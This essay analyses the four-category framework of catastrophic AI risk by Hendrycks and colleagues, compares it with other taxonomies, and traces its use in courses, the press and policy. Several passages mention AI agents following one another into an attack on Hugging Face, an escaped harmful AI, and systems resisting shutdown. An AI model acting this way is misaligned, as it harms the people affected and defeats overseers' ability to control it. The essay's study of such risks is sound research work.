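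In a world with no malicious users, accidents or rogue AIs, some of the risks in the chapter on racing would disappear. Rushed products would no longer fail, and a flash war couldn't begin with a false alarm. But enfeeblement could still happen, because it requires only that companies keep giving work to systems that do it well.

Some wars might also fall outside the four categories. New weapons can make it unclear which country is stronger, so a government may start a war it wrongly believes it would win. That could happen even if every weapon worked perfectly, though a strict reader might count the war itself as malicious use.

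Organizational risks are less independent of the other categories. If a company leaks a model, someone still has to misuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "gain-of-function" research, in which researchers deliberately train a harmful AI to study it. If such a system escaped and kept pursuing its harmful goal, it would be a rogue AI by the time it did any damage. The clearest exception is a plain malfunction in a system that controls something deadly, such as a missile battery.

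With other technologies, an accident alone could in principle cause a catastrophe. Before the first nuclear test, a Manhattan Project scientist calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, thought the calculation was probably wrong, but the team was still debating it on the day of the test. If it had been right, everyone would have died without anyone misusing the bomb. It's harder to think of an AI accident like this, because an AI system usually has to do something, or help someone do something, before it causes a catastrophe.

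So racing has at least one catastrophic outcome of its own, while weak organizations mostly make the other risks more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this difference doesn't matter, because they chose their categories as places to intervene. A city can sensibly count drunk drivers, bad brakes and unlit junctions as separate causes of road deaths because it needs different people to fix each one, even though all three may contribute to the same crash.

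This is a good reply, but the remedies don't fit the categories as neatly as it suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend anomaly detection (software that spots unusual behavior) against malicious use, and again for cyberdefense in the chapter on racing. They put legal liability under malicious use, but they also want it to cover systems that fail to do what their users intend. They list documentation of training data under racing because, they argue, careless use of data adds to the "frenzied pace" of development. That connection is weak, and documentation might be just as useful for finding out why a model went wrong.

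Other people also choose different places to intervene. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, a forum post about ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, groups some misuse with misalignment because developers can directly reduce both through alignment research. This grouping makes much more sense for a researcher who trains models than for the police, since the same training might teach a model both to refuse a terrorist and to obey its developers.

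The distinction between the AI race and organizational risks works best as a division of responsibility. A company can improve its own security, but it can't end a race by itself. Few of the objections above apply to this distinction, but it means the categories depend partly on who can act, as well as on what causes the harm.

### What do the categories leave out?

A catastrophe might be something a person intended, something an AI was pursuing, or neither. Malicious use and rogue AIs cover the first two fairly well. Organizational risks and the AI race have to cover everything else, and they miss some cases, because competition isn't the only social force that can lead people to outcomes they didn't want.

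A carefully run world government with no rivals might still hand one decision after another to AI because the AI did the job better, until nobody could take the decisions back. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that people may give up functions "out of convenience", but they discuss this under the AI race, and an agreement between competitors wouldn't prevent it.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a wider group of such cases "accumulative" existential risks from AI, as distinct from "decisive" ones such as a sudden takeover. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes accumulative risk as a series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

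Risks like this are easy to miss when we classify disasters by the cause closest to the harm. Suppose that a country has one serious power failure a year, and that each has a 0.1% chance of turning into a catastrophe. If growing dependence on AI doubles this chance every five years, it will be 6.4% after 30 years. An investigator who looked only at the final power failure would find nothing unusual about it, although similar failures had been 64 times less dangerous a generation earlier. (These numbers are invented.)

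The Overview covers much of this under other names. Enfeeblement is accumulative, and so is the loss of a shared sense of what is true, which the chapter on malicious use covers. The chapter on organizations lists products whose harm went unnoticed for years, including leaded gasoline, asbestos and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. But the examples are scattered over three chapters, none of which explains what the examples have in common.

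Bringing them together would also show that similar outcomes can need different remedies. In Chin's account of gradual loss of control, people lose their autonomy because AI takes over paid work until they can't afford to live. Paying everyone a generous income might prevent that, but it wouldn't prevent enfeeblement, which can happen to people who have plenty to live on. Intervening early is difficult in both cases because people want useful AI.

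Interactions among many AI systems are another possible gap. Chin says such risks arise when "the cause of harm cannot be traced back to a single agent". The Overview gives two good examples, flash wars and natural selection among AIs, and puts both under the AI race. It also mentions that AIs might cooperate with unlimited numbers of other AIs. But its chapter on rogue AIs is mostly about how one system acquires a bad goal, and that doesn't fully explain why so many of OpenAI's agents followed one another into the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that behaves well when tested alone might not behave well among many other agents.

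Some risks are missing altogether. Chin includes environmental harm from the energy that data centers use, while the Overview mentions emissions only as an example of a collective action problem. The omission seems reasonable for a paper about catastrophes. According to a figure Chin cites, the 200 leading digital companies produce 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions, and only part of that is due to AI. The share could grow, but AI would still be one of many contributors to climate change.

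None of the four categories includes harm to AI systems themselves. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a subdomain for the treatment of AIs that might be sentient. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI rights mostly as a danger, because people who believe AIs have rights might refuse to switch off a harmful system. If AIs could suffer, and companies ran billions of copies, their treatment might be a moral catastrophe, but nobody knows how to establish whether AIs can be sentient.

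Sorting risks by cause has the advantage that the categories can cover hazards no one has foreseen. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI might help people invent dangerous technologies that nobody can imagine today. A list of hazards would need a new entry for each such technology, but "malicious use" would already cover using one to kill people.

### Would several dimensions work better than four categories?

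Chin proposes describing each risk by its position on seven dimensions, which avoids having to choose one category. The method hasn't replaced the older ones, but it has attracted some notice, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists it among the additions for that December. Here is how the dimensions might apply to a flash war, a hazard that Chin doesn't code:

| Dimension | What it asks | Flash war |
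|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful? | Both: the warning system fails, and the retaliation works as designed |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | Both: people hand over the decision, and machines make it |
| Polarity | Is there one agent, or do several interact? | Several |
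| Linearity | Is there a simple chain of events, or are there feedback loops? | Feedback loops |
| Reach | Does it harm people outside the activity? | Yes |
| Order | Is it a direct effect of AI or a reaction to another effect? | Direct |

This is much more informative than the label "AI race". The row on competency suggests two separate fixes, a more reliable warning system and a slower response to its warnings. The rows on polarity and linearity suggest that testing one army's system by itself would miss the danger, because each system might look safe until it interacted with the other. Chin recommends mapping the interactions between agents and using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Rival armies would find it difficult to do this together, but each could at least simulate the other.

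The dimensions also separate hazards that the Overview puts in the same chapter. If a company releases a chatbot too early and it gives someone dangerous medical advice, that harm also results from racing. But it involves one system and a simple chain of events, so ordinary product testing has a good chance of catching the problem.

None of the seven dimensions covers why the armies automated their retaliation, so the coding leaves out the race. The codes would be the same if both armies had done it to save money, but a bigger defense budget might help then, whereas a treaty might help if they were racing each other. "AI race" is therefore the more useful description for somebody deciding whether to negotiate with a rival.

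Chin partly makes up for this with pathway models, which are flowcharts from a hazard to its consequences. A pathway for a flash war could run from fear of a surprise attack, through automated retaliation and a false alarm, to war. Governments could try to interrupt it at almost any step, for instance by agreeing not to automate, requiring a person to approve each strike, or using a hotline to report a malfunction. Chin's own pathway for geopolitical risk begins with an AI race, so racing still appears in Chin's account, but as the first step in a pathway instead of as a category.

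Chin acknowledges that a pathway covers only one scenario. The models also contain no probabilities, so a government that drew 50 pathways would still have to decide which to work on first.

The dimensions are also hard to apply consistently. Chin's main discussion codes gradual loss of control as "variable" in both competency and order, but the summary table codes it as "competent" and "first-order". Chin also codes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as having an "internalized" reach, which means that they mostly affect people directly involved in the activity. That can't be right for a pandemic, which would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the weapon or the AI.

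More dimensions give readers more chances to disagree. If two readers agree on each dimension 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all seven only $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of the time. But they would see where they disagreed. For example, two people who argue over whether the attack on Hugging Face was a case of rogue AI or an organizational failure might find that they disagree only about whether the agents intended harm.

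The seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, and Chin uses very few of them. Chin gives chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control the same codes on five dimensions. They differ only in who acts and whether that actor intends harm, which is roughly how the Overview already separates malicious use from rogue AIs. Chin also never uses the code for an AI that fails at its task, and none of the six risks in the paper is an accident inside an AI company. Chin doesn't claim that the six are a complete list, but they don't cover the misconfigured hacking tests of 2026, which fit easily under organizational risks.

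## How has the framework been used in teaching and advocacy?

The four categories fit on a single slide and are much easier to remember than Chin's 192 combinations. It's fairly easy to find people who have taught them, but much harder to tell whether the categories have influenced governments, because many officials worry about the same dangers and could have learned about them elsewhere.

### The textbook

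Hendrycks reused the Overview as the first chapter of his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which CRC Press published in 2025. The chapter has the same four categories in the same order, and long passages are almost unchanged. The book is free online and assumes no background in AI.

The biggest difference is that the textbook chapter offers less advice than the Overview. The Overview promises practical suggestions and an "ideal vision" for each category, while the same paragraph in the textbook promises only examples and stories. The contents list has no sections of suggestions, and the appendix of frequently asked questions is gone, though one sentence still promises to finish the discussion of malicious use with ways to reduce it. Hendrycks describes the chapter as informal background, so he presumably left the remedies for later. But a student who stops after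 this first chapter will have learned little about how to prevent the disasters it describes.

Hendrycks matches each category "loosely" to one of the later chapters. The page counts below come from the contents lists, so they are approximate.

| Category | Pages in the Overview | Pages in the textbook's first chapter | Later chapter | Pages in that chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 7 | 8 | Governance | 49 |
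| AI race | 12 | 14 | Collective Action Problems | 84 |
| Organizational risks | 9 | 9 | Safety Engineering | 62 |
| Rogue AIs | 9 | 11 | Single-Agent Safety | 61 |

Racing gets the most space every time, which fits the priority the authors give it. Organizational risks get about as much space as rogue AIs, which is unusual for a book on AI safety. But the later chapters cover much more than the categories they match. For example, the chapter on safety engineering includes the mathematics of rare, extreme events, and the one on collective action includes game theory and natural selection.

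Malicious use is an odd match for governance, since laws and treaties also matter for the AI race. The two are probably paired because both involve access to AI. The governance chapter has a section on how widely to distribute AI, which is the main dilemma in the Overview's discussion of misuse.

The textbook also has a long section on bias and fairness, a subject that the Overview barely touches. Hendrycks still leaves many present harms, including privacy breaches and environmental damage, to other writers because he thinks they have already covered these well.

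### The courses

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a free online course based on the textbook from July to October 2024. According to CAIS's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, participants spent nine weeks on readings and small-group discussions, typically reading for two or three hours a week and then joining a two-hour video call with a facilitator. They spent another four weeks on a project of their own. The course took about five hours a week, or 65 hours in total.

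The chapter on catastrophic risks was the reading for the second week, so participants spent roughly five hours on the four categories. CAIS also considered an advanced track that would skip both this week and the first, which covered how AI works. It evidently saw the categories as introductory material that experienced students didn't need.

The only enrollment figure comes from the Center for AI Safety, which advertises the course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders" without distinguishing people who enrolled from people who finished. The number of certificates issued would be more informative, since participants had to attend the first part and submit a project to get one.

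The course continued after 2024. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists to join that winter's group, arguing that economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between countries. This argument concerns the AI race, and a course limited to technical research on rogue AI would have been harder to promote to the same people.

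Some participants also chose subjects well outside rogue AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Print edition* page lists winning projects from spring 2025 on helping insiders keep AI safe and on whether China will centralize its computing power. One honorable mention is titled "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" CAIS chose which projects to honor, so the list may reflect its interests as much as what students learned.

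Other groups have also taught the material. AISIG, a student group in Groningen, the Netherlands, had taken more than 40 students through an older program called AI Safety Fundamentals. It announced that it would switch to the CAIS course in 2024–2025 because the new course went beyond control and misalignment to cover malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement. CAIS advertised the course in almost the same words, so the group may have been repeating the advertisement. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, has used CAIS's web summary of the Overview as a reading.

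All of this is evidence that people teach the framework, but it doesn't show that the framework helps students think more clearly. A study could test this by giving some students the four categories and others a plain list of hazards, then asking both groups to suggest remedies for an unfamiliar incident.

### Where did organizational risks go?

In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced a free introductory course on AI safety on Coursera, an online learning platform. Hendrycks describes it as a shorter, updated version of the textbook, with three modules on what AI can do, its main risks and how to govern it. CAIS advertises the risks as "malicious use, competitive pressures, and loss of control". This list includes recognizable versions of three of the four categories but omits organizational risks.

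The list gives examples, so it may be incomplete. The governance module could also cover organizational failures, since the textbook's governance chapter has a section on how companies govern themselves. Students would then learn about a company's safety rules as part of the solution, and might hear less about how companies cause accidents.

Hendrycks still lists organizational risks among the topics of the longer course, but separately from his examples of sources of risk. Those examples are malicious use, accidents and rogue AI, and he then adds "the role of AI racing dynamics and organizational risks". This is close to the objection that racing and weak organizations are conditions that make other risks worse.

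If a short course has to leave out one category, organizational risks are probably the easiest to drop, because they mostly do harm through the other three categories. But students who work at AI companies would lose the category most useful to them.

### From one sentence to four categories

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS says that over 700 leading researchers and public figures have signed it. They include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Bill Gates.

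The statement didn't say how AI could cause extinction or what anyone should do about it. This made it easier to sign, since people who disagreed on those questions could still support it. It also means that signing the statement wasn't an endorsement of the four categories.

The Overview came out about three weeks later and supplied the missing explanation. The Center for AI Safety introduced the paper in its newsletter by citing a poll in which 42% of chief executives at a Yale summit agreed that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. It then asked why AI was such a risk and offered the paper as the answer. The authors presumably started the paper well before the statement, so the timing suggests a coordinated campaign more than a response to the publicity.

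The newsletter presents all four categories in plain language, but it changes some of the content. Its discussion of organizations starts with Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", whereas the paper's starts with the Challenger disaster. The motto is more familiar to most readers, but it makes organizational risks look more like a result of commercial haste, which the paper tried to treat separately. The newsletter also recommends learning from high-reliability organizations such as "space agencies, and nuclear power plants". These can be very safe, but they are strange examples because the paper uses Challenger and Chernobyl as warnings.

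One of the policies also changed. The newsletter lists "restricting sources of training data". Under the web summary's version, companies would only have to report their sources, so they could comply and still train on any data they chose.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later posted the web summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible. CAIS said it wanted to make the research more accessible and its policy recommendations easier to share.

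### A list that can survive a skeptic

The web summary ends with answers to 12 objections, some of which show why four categories are useful in an argument. For example, the Center for AI Safety responds to the objection that AI is only dangerous if it wants power by saying that people could misuse an AI without that drive, or hand control to it because of competition.

Another objection is that people could switch off a dangerous AI. CAIS answers that a disaster might happen too quickly, people might depend on the system, criminals might control it, or the system might resist. It adds that campaigns for AI rights could also get in the way, and cites Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia as a sign of this. But granting a robot a symbolic honor is very different from refusing to shut down a dangerous system.

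Arguments of this kind don't need every part to be right. Suppose somebody thinks each category has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%.$$

If a skeptic persuades them that rogue AI is impossible, the figure falls only to 14.3%. By contrast, rejecting one premise of Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking would be enough to reject its conclusion.

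The four categories often overlap as routes to disaster, so a reader who adds up the risks from each chapter could count the same disaster several times and come away more worried than the evidence justifies.

CAIS also answered people who accepted the risks but thought that slowing AI down would require an invasive surveillance state. It argues that governments could track the specialized chips that AI needs, much as they track uranium, and that few organizations can afford enough chips to build the most advanced systems. This is a good answer for the largest models, but tracking chips would do much less about a dangerous model that somebody has already leaked, because running a model generally takes far fewer chips than training it.

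### What the stories and pictures were for

Hendrycks and colleagues included stories to show how each kind of risk could lead to a catastrophe. A chief risk officer who signs off on a model against her own judgment is much easier to picture than an abstract phrase such as "weak safety culture".

But a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, because every added detail makes it more convincing while making it less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole story has about a 3% chance of coming true. Hendrycks and colleagues call the stories hypothetical, but a reader may remember the story better than the caveat.

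One picture shows an AI assistant giving a non-expert directions for making biological and chemical weapons, and its caption states the claim in full. A reader who only skimmed the pictures and captions would get much of the argument, but not the evidence or the qualifications.

Hendrycks and colleagues included the positive visions to show that the risks were "serious but not insurmountable", since readers who think disaster is inevitable have little reason to support a new law. CAIS seems to have found the visions harder to pass on than the warnings. The web summary leaves out both the visions and the stories. The newsletter has a section headed "Positive visions for the future of AI", but it mostly lists policies.

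### The press

FOX6's *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* (2023) appeared on June 28, about a week after the Overview. It covers all four categories, mostly in the authors' own words, and includes some of their suggestions for each. It also repeats their example of Soviet nail factories, which made useless nails that were tiny when officials counted them and giant when officials weighed them.

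Readers of the story also saw links to other headlines, one of which warned that AI could go "Terminator". The story itself gave organizational accidents about as much attention as rogue AI, so the four categories may have helped broaden a discussion that could easily have focused on killer robots.

The Decoder's *The four categories of catastrophic AI risks* (2023) is a shorter summary that also lists all four. It calls the paper an overview of "all" catastrophic AI risks, which is more than the authors claimed. It mentions the stories and ideal scenarios but doesn't describe them.

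Neither outlet quoted an outside expert on whether the categories made sense. The coverage spread the categories beyond the paper's readers and is good evidence that they were easy to repeat. It doesn't show that anyone had tested the categories or changed their mind because of them.

### Did governments use the categories?

Hendrycks told Fox News Digital that he hoped the paper would be "useful for government leaders". A law or official report that adopted its categories, or credited it with influencing a decision, would be the best evidence that it was. Some of the most prominent official documents cover the same concerns but categorize them differently.

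The bill most closely linked to CAIS is California's Senate Bill 1047, which CAIS's lobbying affiliate co-sponsored and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It defined "critical harms" mainly by their results, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This makes sense in a law, because a court can measure deaths and damage more easily than it can decide whether an AI race caused them. But the bill would also have required developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut down their models, which resemble the Overview's advice.

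The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which experts wrote for a group of governments, had four headings of its own: malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks and "cross-cutting risk factors", the last of which included competition between developers. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also names four risks, but they are different ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Unlike an AI race, these are all risks that a company can test a model for.

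The White House accord of September 2026 overlaps most with the framework's advice on organizations. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists outside assessments, a board committee, controls on models during training and use, and an internal team to oversee those controls.

The companies' existing practices are a simpler explanation for the striking resemblance than a paper from 2023. CAIS itself says that the commitments don't seem to go much further than what leading companies were already doing. Audits are also standard in banking and other industries, so the idea need not have come from a theory of AI risk.

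CAIS thinks the most important part of the accord may be the companies' promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and a lawsuit had already accused four AI companies of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and slow their improvement. If the accord protects such meetings, it could address the AI race as well as organizational risks.

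### How Hendrycks regrouped the risks

The Center for AI Safety dates *Superintelligence Strategy* to March 2025. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They treated AI as a national security problem and sorted the dangers into strategic competition between states, terrorism and loss of control.

These correspond roughly to the AI race, malicious use and rogue AIs. Organizational risks are no longer a category. Some remedies remain, such as better information security, but the aim is now mainly to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists and rivals.

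Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence here means that a country trying to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Competitiveness includes making more AI chips at home, so that a country doesn't depend on a vulnerable supplier.

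In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted countries to cooperate rather than race, and suggested a joint international project. The later strategy instead assumes that rivalry will continue and tries to make it less dangerous. It may be more realistic about what governments will accept, but it depends on each side being able to see what the other is building, and on a country that suffers sabotage not responding with something worse.

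Richard Danzig's point about deterrence and accidents, quoted in the Overview, is a good objection to relying on this strategy. The threat of sabotage could make a government more cautious about seeking dominance, but it wouldn't help engineers find bugs or encourage them to report them. The missing category, organizational risks, covered those problems.

The change partly reflects a new audience and new co-authors, since neither Mazeika nor Woodside worked on the strategy. But the interest in deterrence has continued, and CAIS's more recent papers include *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* (2026), which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with six others. That year the two also contributed to *AI Wellbeing*, on measuring and improving the "functional pleasure and pain" of AI systems, a subject missing from the framework.

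### Another list of four

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse and misalignment are close to the Overview's malicious use and rogue AIs, but mistakes and structural risks differ from organizational risks and the AI race more than their names suggest.

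Shah and colleagues use "mistake" to mean that an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI that manages a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. The Overview classes an employee leaking a model as an organizational risk, but the leak wouldn't be a mistake in this sense, because the AI didn't do anything.

Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, so changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm. The category includes racing, but also people gradually handing decisions to AI because it's convenient, so it fills one of the gaps in the Overview.

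Two lists of AI risks with almost the same four parts can support nearly opposite priorities. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, where they think a developer's technical work can help most. Hendrycks and colleagues gave racing and organizations their own chapters so that readers would pay more attention to them.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics objected to CAIS's campaign almost immediately. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate the debate, while people already harmed by AI struggle to be heard. Biased software can lead to a wrongful arrest, for example, and politicians who spend time on extinction have less time for such harms.

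The Center for AI Safety replies that society can work on both kinds of risk at once, just as it studies different diseases and tries to prevent both climate change and nuclear war. It adds that the two are connected, because mass surveillance could help create a permanent dictatorship and AI could make extreme inequality worse.

The comparison with diseases is weaker than it looks, since researchers who study different diseases do compete for money. What matters is whether talk of catastrophe increases the total amount of attention that AI risks receive. If catastrophic risks take up a share $s$ of that attention, present harms lose nothing as long as the total grows by a factor of at least

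$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If the share is 20%, the total has to grow by 25%. That seems quite possible for a subject most people had barely considered before 2023, but it's harder for a legislature with a fixed number of days in session.

Some measures, such as audits and legal liability, can help with both present and future harms. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety argued that nobody should use AI systems they don't understand to recommend criminal penalties, make hiring decisions or approve mortgages. That rule would protect people now. But testing wastewater for engineered viruses wouldn't help someone who was denied a mortgage because of a biased algorithm.

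CAIS also argues for starting early, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. This is a good argument against waiting for more advanced AI before thinking about safety. It doesn't settle how to divide attention, and it applies equally to bias, which is also easier to fix before a company has built its business around the system.

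In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

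This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey measures what people say after reading a few headlines. Foundations choosing grants and newspapers choosing front-page stories could still favor dramatic risks even if the public cares about both.

Some campaigners now use present harms to argue for slowing AI down, a demand that was mostly associated with extinction risk in 2023. Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 online creators launched in October 2026, wants an international agreement to do this. According to the Center for AI Safety, its reasons include effects on children, deepfakes and mass surveillance. Campaigns benefit from naming any problem their audience cares about, so citing these harms doesn't show that they will get their share of attention in any laws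 that follow.

The editorial in *Nature* also objected that describing AI as all-powerful encourages countries to compete for it, and CAIS's reply doesn't address this. The Overview compares the destructive potential of AI to that of nuclear weapons. A government could read that as a reason for restraint or as a reason to develop the technology first. If enough governments read it the second way, the campaign would add to the risk that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.
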